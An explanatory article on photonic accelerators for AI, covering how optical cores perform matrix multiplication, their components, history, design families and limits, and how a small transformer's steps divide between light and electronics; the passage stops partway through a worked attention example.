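# Photonic accelerators for AI: how computing with light works, what limits it, and what it could change about who controls AI compute

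## What is a photonic accelerator, and which part of an AI chip's work does it take over?

A photonic accelerator is a processor that uses light to perform part of a neural network's arithmetic, usually matrix multiplication. Electronic circuits around the optical core store the numbers, feed them in, read out the results and carry out the steps that light handles badly. Researchers have built machines of this general type for about fifty years, but almost all AI still runs on electronic chips.

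### The arithmetic in a neural network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers of its own, adds up the products and passes on a new list. A layer with three inputs and two outputs needs six such numbers, for example these:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

If the inputs are 4, 1 and 2, the layer calculates:

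- Output 1: (2 × 4) + (−1 × 1) + (0.5 × 2) = 8
- Output 2: (1 × 4) + (3 × 1) + (−2 × 2) = 3

The grid is a matrix, the list of inputs is a vector, and the step is a matrix-vector multiplication. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum is called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. Engineers count each MAC as two operations, so this layer's six MACs are 12 operations. A layer with N inputs and N outputs takes N squared MACs, so doubling N quadruples the number of MACs.

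The six numbers in the grid are the layer's weights, which the network has learned. The values that pass through the network, called activations, change with every new input. After the multiplication, a layer usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each output, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Without that step, a single matrix could replace two layers in a row.

Training searches for good weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring its errors, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce them. Inference is using the trained network. Matrix multiplication dominates the computation in both. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, reports that matrix multiplication makes up the vast majority of modern AI inference, whether the network is recognizing images or generating text.

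A computer stores each value using a fixed number of bits, which limits its precision. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so 4 bits give 16 and 8 bits give 256. Language models commonly use 16 bits per weight, though many run well on 8 or fewer.

### What a GPU spends its time and energy on

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with thousands of arithmetic circuits that work in parallel. A large model's weights do not fit on the processor, so they are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor. The GPU loads the weights into its arithmetic circuits as it computes each layer.

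Fetching data from memory takes far more energy than the arithmetic. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a tool for predicting the energy use of language models, gives figures for Nvidia's A100 chip. One 16-bit operation in the chip's matrix units takes 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading one byte takes 37.68 picojoules from the L2 cache, a small memory on the chip, and 104.88 picojoules from HBM. A MAC is two operations, so it takes 1.4 picojoules, while fetching its 16-bit weight from HBM takes about 210, or 150 times as much. For the newer H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 picojoules per operation and 11.68 per bit from memory, which makes the ratio about 180.

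Fetching a weight from memory takes less time and energy per calculation if the chip can use that weight many times. A language model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt, and the chip applies each weight it fetches to all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights again for each new token. When an A100 runs a model with 8 billion weights for a single user, each new token requires reading about 16 gigabytes, which takes roughly 8 milliseconds and 1.7 joules. The useful arithmetic takes about 0.011 joules, and the matrix units wait for data most of the time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore treats decode as primarily a memory bandwidth problem and secondarily an arithmetic one.

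Operators reduce the problem by batching, which means running many users' requests through the same weights together. On the A100 figures, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights when about 150 tokens share each read. GPUs also waste some arithmetic because their matrix units work on blocks of fixed size and fill out narrow jobs with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues traced up to 20.5% of the energy used above idle to this padding in small-batch decoding of an 8-billion-weight Llama model.

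An optical core does the work of the matrix units, but by itself it doesn't reduce the time or energy needed to fetch data from memory. In the single-user example, a multiplier that used no energy would save less than 1% of the energy spent on reading from memory and useful arithmetic. It could save much more in prefill, training and large batches.

### The parts of an optical processor

Most designs draw on the same short list of components:

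- A laser supplies steady light of a known color, or wavelength.
- A waveguide is a strip of transparent material on a chip that confines light and steers it, much as an optical fiber does over longer distances.
- A modulator changes the brightness or the phase of the light in response to a voltage, and so writes a number onto the beam.
- A photodetector turns light back into an electric current. When several beams fall on one detector, the current can represent their sum.
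- A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns the bits of a stored number into the voltage that drives a modulator.
- An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) measures the voltage coming from a detector and writes it down as bits.

In a typical machine, digital-to-analog converters and modulators turn activations from electronic memory into light, which enters the optical circuit. The circuit holds the weights, for instance as the settings of adjustable elements that each let through a fraction of the light. Photodetectors turn the output light into electrical signals, and analog-to-digital converters digitize these and return them to memory. Engineers call the optical circuit alone a photonic tensor core. Its performance can differ greatly from the whole machine's because the converters, laser and memory also draw power.

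The accelerator needs DACs and ADCs because its optical part is analog. A digital circuit represents a number as ones and zeros, and every transistor pushes its signal back toward a clean one or zero, so small disturbances die out. An analog circuit represents the number directly as a physical quantity, so half brightness can stand for 0.5. One beam can then carry a number that would need many digital wires, but nothing cleans up the signal, and any flicker in the laser or noise in the detector ends up in the answer. McMahon (2023), in *The physics of optical computing*, puts the practical limit for any analog computer at around 10 bits of effective precision. That is too imprecise for bookkeeping, but many neural networks lose little accuracy when they run inference with integers of fewer than 8 bits.

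Digital computing with light would avoid the noise of analog computing, but it needs an optical transistor, in which one beam switches another. Beams of light barely affect each other, and after decades of work optical transistors still do not compete with electronic ones. Current projects have mostly given up on general-purpose optical computers and build special-purpose analog ones instead.

### Optical links are not optical processors

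The phrase "optical chip" covers products with very different purposes. Telecom companies have long bought chips that send and receive data over fiber, and a commercial transceiver handling 400 gigabits per second draws about 10 watts. An optical interconnect uses similar parts to carry data unchanged over shorter distances, between the racks, boards or chips of a computer. In 2026 Nvidia and Broadcom began shipping network switches with optical parts inside the processor package, but those switches still do all their processing with transistors. An optical processor is meant to compute with light, multiplying a matrix by a vector.

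Optical links are much easier to build than optical processors. A link's receiver only has to tell light from dark, or distinguish a few levels of brightness, so it can tolerate a good deal of noise. Converting electricity to light and back is also worthwhile over a long enough distance, because metal wires lose much more of the signal. By McMahon's comparison, an electrical signal at 10 gigahertz fades about 10,000 times as strongly per meter as an optical one. In a processor, the calculation itself has to make the conversion worthwhile.

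Optical links and optical processing have long been separate fields. In Optics & Photonics News' *Perspectives on the '80s* (1990), the Stanford engineer Joseph Goodman dated the birth of optical interconnects to the first half of the 1980s, when chip designers began to see that wires, rather than transistors, would limit their machines. Optical links became a large industry, but optical processing did not. Decades later, Athale and Psaltis observed in *Optical Computing* that people widely use optics to communicate, store, display and sense information, but hardly at all to compute.

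### Light is not faster than wire in the way people think

Light in a photonic chip travels at most about twice as fast as an electrical signal in an ordinary chip, which is too small a difference to justify a new kind of computer. The common explanation for optical computing, that light travels faster than electricity, is therefore wrong. Electrons drift slowly, but the signal they carry is an electromagnetic wave that moves at a good fraction of the speed of light in vacuum. On McMahon's figures, light in a silicon waveguide travels at about 40% of that speed, a signal on a printed circuit board at about 43%, and a signal in the wires of an ordinary chip at about 20%, or up to 50% with careful design.

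Delay grows faster with length in a wire than in a waveguide, a channel that guides light across a chip. A wire has resistance, and it also has capacitance, so it must fill with charge before its far end reaches a new voltage. In a long thin wire both rise with length, so the delay grows with the square of the length. Designers break up such wires with repeaters, small amplifiers that take up area and power. Connecting one output to many inputs adds more capacitance, and digital designers usually stop at fewer than ten inputs before they add another stage. A waveguide has no charging delay, so light's travel time grows only in proportion to distance, and light crosses a centimeter of chip in less than 100 trillionths of a second. Optical systems, especially those that send beams through open space, can copy one signal to more than a thousand destinations without a charging delay. Matrix multiplication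 needs this copying because every input has to reach every output.

Many light signals can also share one path. Photons carry no electric charge, so beams of different wavelengths can run through the same waveguide with very little interference, and a filter can separate them at the end. Telecom companies use this to send more than 10 trillion bits per second through one fiber. In a processor, each wavelength can carry a different number through the same component at the same time.

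Photonic accelerators could also save energy. A fixed optical circuit performs multiplications as light passes through it, without switching transistors for each one. Most of the energy is then used to handle the N inputs and N outputs, rather than the N squared multiplications between them. However, the electronics that handle those inputs and outputs can easily use enough energy to cancel the savings.

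Electronic chips, however, are much denser than photonic ones. A square centimeter of advanced chip holds about 10 billion transistors, compared with roughly a million optical components on a photonic chip. McMahon calculates that an H100 performs about 4 million 8-bit multiplications per clock cycle. An optical processor has to compensate by running faster, using many wavelengths or extending into the third dimension, and probably by doing several of these together. Optics capable of 100 trillion cycles per second don't help if the modulators and converters can supply only 10 billion numbers per second on each channel.

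### Fifty years of optical neural computing

Brady and Nero (2026), in *Dense Holographic Associative Memories*, trace the idea to Pieter van Heerden, who proposed more than 60 years ago that a hologram could act as a memory, returning a whole stored image when given part of it. The parts to build such a machine did not yet exist, but engineers in the 1960s could build an optical correlator, which uses lenses and a hologram to compare an incoming image with a stored one. This amounts to a single artificial neuron.

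By the mid-1970s, engineers were proposing electro-optical matrix multipliers for jobs that needed only 6 to 8 bits of accuracy, a range that designers still aim for. Goodman, Dias and colleagues (1980) described a working system that stored the matrix, used a row of infrared light-emitting diodes to supply the input vector, and read the result with a row of photodiodes. It processed 100 million data samples per second, and its builders thought 10 billion was possible.

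Interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s, and interest in optical computing revived with it. An optical version of the Hopfield network, in which every neuron connects to every other, followed in 1985. *Experimental Demonstrations of Optical Neural Computers*, by Hsu, Brady and Psaltis, then described one machine that recalled images through a loop of light and another that learned by changing a hologram inside a crystal.

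Demetri Psaltis and Yong Qiao described a larger system at Caltech in Optics & Photonics News. It had 100 inputs, about 90,000 hidden neurons and 26 outputs, one for each letter of the alphabet. Two crystals stored the connections as holograms. The connections in the first were random, and those in the second were trained with 104 exposures, one for each handwritten sample. The system recognized all 104 samples but only 60% of 520 characters it had not seen before, compared with 4% for guessing. Psaltis and Qiao called this far below what a useful reader would need and blamed the training method, which left the first layer random. They calculated that with faster modulators, the system's 10 million connections could have performed a trillion multiplications per second, a very high rate for 1990.

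This work led nowhere partly because of the materials. Wagner (1990), in *Report on the Workshop on Optical Neural Networks*, which covers a meeting of 39 researchers in Wyoming, describes crystals whose holograms slowly erased as the machine read them, so a trained network lost its training. The bigger worry at the meeting was competition from electronics. Engineers from AT&T Bell Labs and Bellcore showed one electronic neural chip after another, and the report's notes conclude that "Optics is shooting at a moving target." Optics promised networks of more than 10,000 neurons, but nobody at the time could say which problems needed networks that large, or whether anyone could train them.

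Some good results still followed, including a 1993 experiment that recognized faces in real time with holographic weights, which Brunner, Bai and Ozcan (2023) single out in *Optical networks for all-optical computing and imaging*. By then interest in neural networks of any kind was fading, while ordinary chips got faster every year without anyone having to change how they worked. The program for the Optical Society of America's December 2015 meeting on the subject, *Optical Computing Incubator* (2015), described the field as largely dormant for the previous 20 years.

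Deep learning gave optical computing the large matrices it had lacked in 1990, but the GPUs that made large neural networks practical were also a much stronger competitor. Meanwhile, heat had begun to limit electronic chips. A modern processor can switch only a few percent of its transistors in any one cycle, largely because it cannot get rid of the heat. Three decades of spending on telecoms and consumer electronics had also produced better lasers, modulators and detectors, along with factories that could put many optical components on one chip. By around 2017, research groups were using light to run small neural networks on silicon chips a few millimeters across, instead of on tables full of lenses and crystals.

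## How does light multiply a vector by a matrix?

A photonic tensor core has to multiply numbers and add up the products. The multiplication is easy with light. If a beam whose brightness represents 0.8 passes through a filter that transmits half the light, the output represents 0.4.

Photonic accelerators add the products in one of two ways. In a coherent design, beams from the same laser overlap and their electric fields add, so two crests make a stronger wave, while a crest and a trough cancel. In an incoherent design, beams that don't interfere, usually because they have different wavelengths, fall on one detector, and its current measures their total power. A field can be negative, but power is proportional to the field's square and can't be, so incoherent designs need extra work to handle negative numbers.

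Most designs fall into four families. Some chips use meshes of interferometers, and others store each weight as the fraction of light that a small element transmits. A third family encodes both the weights and the inputs in light, and a fourth uses lenses and masks in open space.

### Interferometer meshes

A Mach-Zehnder interferometer (MZI) takes light from two waveguides, mixes it between two paths, delays the light in one path and mixes it again. The delay sets how the light divides between the two outputs. Another delay, at one of the inputs, shifts that input's wave before it enters. Clements, Humphreys and colleagues (2016), in *An Optimal Design for Universal Multiport Interferometers*, describe the device with two angles, θ for the division of the light and φ for the delay at the input:

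| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | e^(iφ) cos θ | −sin θ |
| Output 2 | e^(iφ) sin θ | cos θ |

Each matrix entry multiplies an electric field. The factor e^(iφ) represents the delay. It equals 1 when there is no delay and −1 when the delay is half a wavelength, which turns the wave upside down. If φ = 0, cos θ = 0.8 and sin θ = 0.6, the device sends 64% of the first input's power to output 1 and 36% to output 2.

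An ideal interferometer neither adds nor removes light, so a mesh of them can only carry out matrices that preserve the total power. Mathematicians call such matrices unitary, and few weight matrices are. But every matrix W has a factorization of this form:

W = U S V*

Here U and V* are unitary, and S scales each channel by its own number, called a singular value. Shen, Harris and colleagues used this singular value decomposition to run a small neural network on a silicon chip in *Deep Learning with Coherent Nanophotonic Circuits* (2016). Light passes through interferometers set to V*, then a column of attenuators that dim each channel according to S, then interferometers set to U.

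With two channels, U and V* need one interferometer each. Take this weight matrix:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.24 | −0.68 |
| Output 2 | 0.82 | −0.24 |

Its factorization gives cos θ = 0.8 and sin θ = 0.6 for V*, singular values of 1 and 0.5, and cos θ = 0.6 and sin θ = 0.8 for U, with φ at 0 in both. If the inputs are 1 and 0.5, the light goes through three steps:

1. V* turns them into (0.8 × 1) − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.5 and (0.6 × 1) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 1.
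2. S leaves the first channel alone and halves the second, which gives 0.5 and 0.5.
3. U turns these into (0.6 × 0.5) − (0.8 × 0.5) = −0.1 and (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7.

Multiplying by W directly gives the same answer: (0.24 × 1) − (0.68 × 0.5) = −0.1, and (0.82 × 1) − (0.24 × 0.5) = 0.7. However, a plain photodetector would read powers of 0.01 and 0.49 and lose the minus sign. To recover the sign, the chip has to mix the output with a reference beam from the same laser, which makes the readout more complex.

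A mesh without amplifiers can't produce more light than it receives. *Complexity-energy trade-off in programmable unitary interferometers* (2025) states that such a mesh can therefore only multiply by matrices whose largest singular value is 1 or less. The example layer in the previous section, with three inputs and two outputs, has a largest singular value of about 3.8. A mesh would have to run it with every weight divided by 3.8, and digital electronics would then multiply the results by 3.8.

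A unitary mesh with N channels needs N(N − 1)/2 interferometers. Two meshes and N attenuators need N² devices, or 4,096 for a 64 by 64 matrix. An older triangular layout sends some of the light through 2N − 3 interferometers. Clements and colleagues rearranged the same number of devices into a rectangle, where no path crosses more than N. Light loses less power in this layout and loses similar amounts on different paths, so the result stays closer to the intended matrix.

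The mesh stores its weights as delays, which small heaters usually maintain by warming the waveguide. The chip used by Shen and colleagues had 56 interferometers and 213 phase shifters, and each phase shifter drew about 10 milliwatts to hold its setting. Heaters take 1 to 10 microseconds to settle, according to *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (Jahannia, Amirany and Dalir, 2026). Before the heaters can be set, a computer has to factor the matrix and calculate every angle, which takes about 1.5 milliseconds for a 12 by 12 matrix on an ordinary processor, according to Zhu and colleagues. A mesh that takes in 5 billion vectors per second could process 7.5 million in that time. Meshes therefore suit weights that stay the same for long periods, but they are too slow for matrices that change with every input, such as those in a language model's attention step.

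Optical loss limits the size of a mesh. Every 10 decibels of loss cuts the light's power by a factor of ten. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, modeled a mesh with N channels in which light crosses up to N + 1 adjustable splitters and loses 0.23 decibels in each. On the longest path, about one thirtieth of the light remains with 64 channels, and about one part in 930 with 128 channels.

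Estimates of the largest practical mesh differ widely. Jahannia and colleagues chose 4 by 4 cores because they expect a chip without amplifiers to tolerate no more than 15 to 20 decibels of loss. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues consider meshes above 100 by 100 feasible with low-loss splitters and list an upper bound of 800 by 800. The company Lightmatter has presented a 64 by 64 mesh, so 4 by 4 is a cautious choice. But the bound of 800 looks far too high, because 801 splitters at 0.23 decibels each would weaken the light by 184 decibels. A mesh of that size would need much better components.

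### Microrings and phase-change crossbars

A microring resonator is a small loop of waveguide next to a straight one. Light enters the loop if a whole number of its wavelengths fits around the loop, and another waveguide on the far side carries that light away. Light at other wavelengths continues along the straight waveguide. Heating the loop shifts the wavelength it diverts, so a partly tuned loop diverts some of the light and lets the rest through.

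Tait, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Neuromorphic Silicon Photonic Networks*, built a small network around banks of such rings, using a scheme called broadcast-and-weight:

1. Each input sets the power of a beam with its own wavelength.
2. All the wavelengths join in one waveguide, and splitters send a copy of the mixture to every output's weight bank.
3. Each bank has one ring per wavelength. The ring sends a fraction d of its light to one detector and leaves 1 − d for another.
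4. The circuit subtracts one detector's current from the other's, so an input x contributes x(1 − 2d).

A ring that diverts 20% of its light therefore gives a weight of 0.6, one that diverts 50% gives 0, and one that diverts 90% gives −0.8. The two detectors also do the adding, because each measures the total power of all the wavelengths that reach it.

An N by N matrix needs N squared rings, so a network of 24 neurons takes 576. Rings are much smaller than interferometers. Tait and colleagues allow 625 square micrometers per weight for rings and 20,000 for a mesh of interferometers. Each ring needs a voltage, but not necessarily its own digital-to-analog converter (DAC). Zhu and colleagues describe a design that puts a capacitor beside each ring to hold its voltage. One DAC can then set many rings in turn, so the number of DACs grows with N instead of N squared.

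The number of usable wavelengths limits ring banks more than chip area does. To weight a fast signal without distorting it, a ring has to respond evenly over a band about ten times as wide as the signal's. A ring's response also repeats at regular intervals of frequency, and all the inputs have to fit inside one interval. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues write this condition as:

interval ≥ N × 10 × samples per second

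A typical silicon ring has an interval of about 1 terahertz. That leaves room for 100 inputs at 1 billion samples per second, but only 10 inputs at 10 billion. Rings also drift with temperature and vary from one to the next, so the chip has to keep measuring and correcting them. Heaters tune most rings, so setting new weights takes microseconds, as it does in a mesh.

A phase-change crossbar stores its weights in a material that can be glassy or crystalline. *Parallel convolution processing using an integrated photonic tensor core* (Feldmann, Youngblood and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which each weight is a patch 3 micrometers across on top of a waveguide. A glassy patch lets most of the light through, a crystalline one absorbs most of it, and a mixture gives values in between. Each input travels along a row on its own wavelength, and couplers send an equal share to every column.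 In each column, the input's light passes through one patch, then couplers merge the light from all the rows into one output waveguide, where a detector measures the sum.

The main attraction of the patches is that they keep their state without power. According to Jahannia and colleagues, they change state in 10 to 100 nanoseconds but wear out after roughly a million to a hundred million writes. A chip that rewrote its weights every microsecond would wear out even the most durable patches in under two minutes. *Photonic tensor cores for machine learning* (2020) proposes switching all the patches at once with tiny electric heaters, which takes a few microseconds.

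Crossbars waste most of their light. Each input is split among n columns, so each column gets 1/n of its power. Merging m beams of different wavelengths into one waveguide then keeps only 1/m of each beam. A 64 by 64 crossbar therefore delivers at most 1/4,096 of each input's power to any one output, before the patches absorb any. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues conclude that limited laser power will keep crossbars to about 100 by 100 or smaller.

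### Why negative numbers cost extra

Crossbars can represent negative weights through subtraction, much as rings do. If a patch can transmit anything from none to all of the light, a designer can let a transmission of 0.5 stand for a weight of zero, so that 0.7 represents +0.2 and 0.3 represents −0.2. Feldmann and colleagues added a reference column to measure how much to subtract from the other columns.

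Negative inputs are harder, because no beam has less than zero power. The general solution is to split both lists of numbers into positive and negative parts:

(x₊ − x₋)(w₊ − w₋) = x₊w₊ − x₊w₋ − x₋w₊ + x₋w₋

One product becomes four. For example, take the inputs 4, 3, −1 and −2 and the weights 2, −1, −5 and 3. The correct answer is 8 − 3 + 5 − 6 = 4. The optics can only calculate these four sums:

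| | Positive weights (2, 0, 0, 3) | Negative weights (0, 1, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive inputs (4, 3, 0, 0) | 8 | 3 |
| Negative inputs (0, 0, 1, 2) | 6 | 5 |

Electronics then combine the four sums as 8 − 3 − 6 + 5 = 4. The chip has to calculate the sums one after another or have several copies of the hardware. A pair of detectors whose signals are subtracted can handle positive and negative weights at once, so the chip needs only two passes, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. Zhu and colleagues estimate that handling signs this way takes two to four times as much hardware and energy.

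Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues use a cheaper method, in which the modulator is half open when the input is zero and other inputs make the light brighter or dimmer. The detector then receives the wanted sum plus a constant that depends only on the weights, and a filter that blocks steady signals removes the constant. This only works while the weights stay fixed. If they change as fast as the inputs, the extra term changes too, and the filter can't separate it from the wanted sum.

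### Sending the weights in as light

In *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication*, Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues (2018) proposed a design in which modulators write both the inputs and the weights onto light from the same laser, rather than storing the weights in the optics. Detectors then multiply the inputs by the weights.

Suppose an input pulse has field a and a weight pulse has field b. A half-silvered mirror or its on-chip equivalent combines them into two beams, with fields (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Each beam goes to its own photodetector. The detectors measure power, and the circuit subtracts one reading from the other:

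(a + b)²/2 − (a − b)²/2 = 2ab

Subtracting one power from the other cancels the squares and leaves twice the product, with the correct sign and without any splitting. If a is 3 and b is −2, the powers are 0.5 and 12.5, and subtracting the second from the first gives −12, twice 3 × −2.

The detectors also add up the products. The inputs arrive as pulses, one after another, each alongside its matching weight, and charge builds up in the detectors until the whole vector has passed. In the example layer from the previous section, the first output had weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and inputs 4, 1 and 2. Three pairs of pulses would add charges in proportion to 8, −1 and 1, for a total of 8. Engineers call this time multiplexing, because the vector is spread over time rather than over many waveguides. The receiver's electronics can be much slower than the pulses because they read the charge only once per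 vector.

In this design, an N-by-N matrix needs N detector pairs, one modulator for the inputs and N for the weights, one per row. Meshes and ring banks need N squared adjustable parts. Because the weights are also a signal, they can change with every pulse, billions of times per second. Zhu and colleagues report a chip that updates its weights at more than 40 gigahertz. It is made of lithium niobate, a crystal that responds very quickly to voltage.

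However, each weight has to come out of memory and through a converter to produce a pulse. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix contains a million weights, so processing one vector takes a million multiplications and a million weight pulses, which removes nearly all the advantage. Hamerly and colleagues suggest splitting each weight pulse among many inputs. With a batch of 100 vectors, the same million weight pulses serve 100 million multiplications. Adding 100,000 input pulses and 100,000 output readings brings the total to 1.2 million conversions, or about 83 multiplications per conversion. The design therefore depends as much as a GPU does on reusing weights.

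The two beams must also come from the same source, travel almost equal distances and keep their waves in step, or the product will be wrong. Hamerly and colleagues tested this method in simulation and argued that free-space optics could extend it to a million neurons or more. Later on-chip versions arrange the detectors in a grid, with inputs entering along the rows and weights along the columns. In an N-by-N grid, each modulated signal serves a whole row or column, so about 2N modulators can feed N² multiplications in every pulse.

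### Lenses, light panels and printed layers

In open space, light can cross a whole plane of weights at once, without wiring for each one. Bagchi, Pietrak and colleagues, some of whom work for the British optical processor company Lumai, describe such a design in *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (2026). A laser feeds 2,048 channels, and a modulator writes one input onto each. Optics stretch each channel into a line of light that covers one row of tiny mirrors, which are set to that row's 2,048 weights. A cylindrical lens, which focuses in only one direction, then focuses the light from each column onto a detector.

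They calculate the peak speed as follows:

operations per second = 2 × wavelengths × 2,048² × vectors per second

At 8 billion vectors per second, this comes to about 67,000 TOPS with one wavelength and 537,000 with eight. These are calculated peaks for a proposed machine, and they assume all 2,048 modulators and detectors per wavelength work at that rate. Each input's light spreads over 2,048 weights, so a larger matrix needs brighter lasers.

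Other systems use display parts. In *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021), the pixels of an organic LED screen supply the inputs. The weights come from a spatial light modulator, a panel whose pixels can each let through a different fraction of the light. A lens then focuses the light for each output onto a detector. Because the numbers are levels of brightness, they cannot be negative.

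*Direct tensor processing with coherent light* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that multiplies two whole matrices in one pass of laser light, whereas older lens systems handle one vector at a time. A panel tilts the light from each row of the first matrix by a different amount, by delaying the wave steadily more along the row. Lenses then overlap the rows, a second panel multiplies the combined light by the second matrix, and more lenses separate the results, because light with different tilts lands in different places. The prototype handled matrices of up to 50 by 50, with a normalized error below 0.1.

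Slow weight changes are the main weakness of these systems. The panels used by Zhang and colleagues refresh 60 times per second. Between refreshes, modulators running at 8 billion vectors per second would deliver 133 million vectors. Micromirrors also change more slowly than the inputs, so Bagchi and colleagues aim for tasks that multiply a very large number of vectors by the same matrix.

The weights of a diffractive network cannot be changed after it is built. In *All-Optical Machine Learning Using Diffractive Deep Neural Networks*, Lin, Rivenson and colleagues (2018) trained a stack of five patterned layers on a computer and then 3D-printed them. Light spreads from every point of one layer to many points of the next, and each point delays it by an amount set during training. The layers are trained to send most of the light from a handwritten digit to the one of ten detectors that represents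 that digit. The simulated network classified 91.75% of test images correctly. The printed version, which used terahertz waves instead of visible light, matched the simulation's classifications for 88% of the 50 digits tested.

Lin and colleagues count about 8 billion connections in this network, but it has only about 200,000 adjustable numbers, one for each point. Kulce, Mengu and colleagues (2021), in *All-Optical Synthesis of an Arbitrary Linear Transformation Using Diffractive Surfaces*, show that any such stack amounts to a single matrix because it has no nonlinear step between its layers, so the word "deep" is misleading too. Extra layers still bring the result closer to the target matrix and waste less light. To reproduce any matrix accurately, the stack needs at least as many adjustable points as the matrix has entries, so a matrix with 64 inputs and 64 outputs needs at least 4,096.

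Once made, the layers use no power beyond the light itself. *Miniaturised transmissive multi-plane light converters via laser-written geometric phase holograms* (2026) describes a device, written by laser inside a piece of glass, that multiplies a vector by a fixed 5 by 5 matrix. Such devices could suit a camera that always does the same job, but they can't load the matrix for the next layer of a large model. Some newer designs add heaters at a few points, which makes them partly adjustable.

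### Sending many signals through the same weights

Multiplexing means sending several signals through the same optical parts at once. Feldmann and colleagues used wavelength multiplexing, with 16 wavelengths, to send four vectors of four numbers each through one crossbar at the same time. Ring banks gain less from wavelength multiplexing because they already use their wavelengths to tell the inputs apart.

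The simpler kind of time multiplexing sends one vector after another through fixed weights. The other kind spreads a single vector over many pulses, as in the design of Hamerly and colleagues.

Mode multiplexing sends several differently shaped patterns of light, called modes, through one wide waveguide and separates them at the end. *MDTransformer* (Serunjogi, Putra and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that uses four modes of a single laser's light to avoid generating many wavelengths. The results so far come from simulation, and the chip is in fabrication.

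Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fully multiplexed photonic tensor computing*, combined these methods in a 4 by 4 chip called FieldCore. Their equation shows what multiplexing can and can't do:

y(k, channel) = sum over r of w(k, r) × x(r, channel)

Here r indexes the inputs, k indexes the outputs, and a "channel" is a combination of wavelength, mode, radio frequency and moment in time. Each channel has its own inputs and outputs, but all channels share the same weights. To keep the weights the same across the chip's two modes, Sun and colleagues widened parts of the waveguide so that a heater would affect both modes almost equally, with a calculated mismatch below 1%.

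By one estimate, FieldCore could carry 1,800 streams of data and perform 69.12 TOPS. Many of those streams come from dividing each beam into as many as 100 radio-frequency bands. The bands share a fixed bandwidth, so with 100 bands, each runs at a hundredth of the speed and the total arithmetic stays the same. Extra wavelengths and modes add speed, but each new stream needs its own modulators, detectors and converters. The extra streams also help only when many vectors need the same weights at once, as in prefill or large batches.

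### How the designs compare

Large models contain matrices far too big for any of these devices to hold. Bagchi and colleagues describe a 12,288 by 24,576 weight matrix that would fill 72 of their 2,048 by 2,048 tiles. A 64 by 64 chip would have to process it in 73,728 pieces, with electronics adding up the partial results. If a single chip took 10 microseconds to load each piece, loading the whole matrix would take about 0.7 seconds. How fast a design can change its weights therefore matters as much as how fast it computes once they are loaded.

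| Design | Where the weights are | Time to change them | Parts for an N by N matrix | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interferometer mesh | Delays, usually held by heaters | 1–10 microseconds, plus time to calculate the settings | N² interferometers and attenuators | Follow weights that change with every input |
| Microring bank | Tuning of each ring | 1–10 microseconds with heaters | N² rings | Take many fast inputs at once |
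| Phase-change crossbar | Transparency of each patch, held without power | 10 nanoseconds to a few microseconds | N² patches | Survive constant rewriting, or grow without losing most of its light |
| Weights sent as light | Electronic memory | Less than a nanosecond | N detector pairs and N + 1 modulators | Save much energy unless many inputs share the weights |
| Lenses and light panels | Pixels or micromirrors | About 17 milliseconds on a 60-hertz panel | N² pixels, N modulators and N detectors | Switch quickly between matrices |
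| Diffractive layers | Shape of the printed layers | Fixed when made | At least N² points | Load a different matrix |

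## Which other parts of a language model can light handle?

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that link the tokens of a text through a step called attention. Multiplication by fixed weights is only part of a transformer's work. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate*, ran a small transformer called BERT-mini on a 16 by 16 optical chip. They divided the work in each layer between light and electronics:

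| Step | What it does | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Projections | Multiplies activations by fixed weights to form queries, keys and values | Light |
| Attention scores | Multiplies queries by keys | Light |
| Softmax | Turns each row of scores into shares that add up to 1 | Electronics |
| Weighted sum | Multiplies the shares by the values | Light |
| Output projection and feed-forward layers | Multiplies activations by fixed weights | Light |
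| GELU | Applies a nonlinear function to each activation | Electronics |
| Residual connection | Adds a step's input back to its output | Electronics |
| Layer normalization | Rescales each token's activations | Electronics |

The model sorted news stories into four topics. On 200 test stories, the optical version averaged 90.5% accuracy across the topics, compared with 93.0% for the all-electronic version.

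### Attention has no fixed weights

For each token, a transformer layer calculates three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies each query by every key to find out how much each token matters to the others, then mixes the values in those proportions:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. For example, suppose a token's query is (1, 0, 2, 1) and the text has three tokens with keys (2, 1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 0). The calculation has three steps:

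1. Multiplying the query by each key gives 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0.
2. Softmax raises e, about 2.718, to each of these powers, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
3. The output is 0.67 times the first token's value, plus 0.24 times the second's and 0.09 times the third's.

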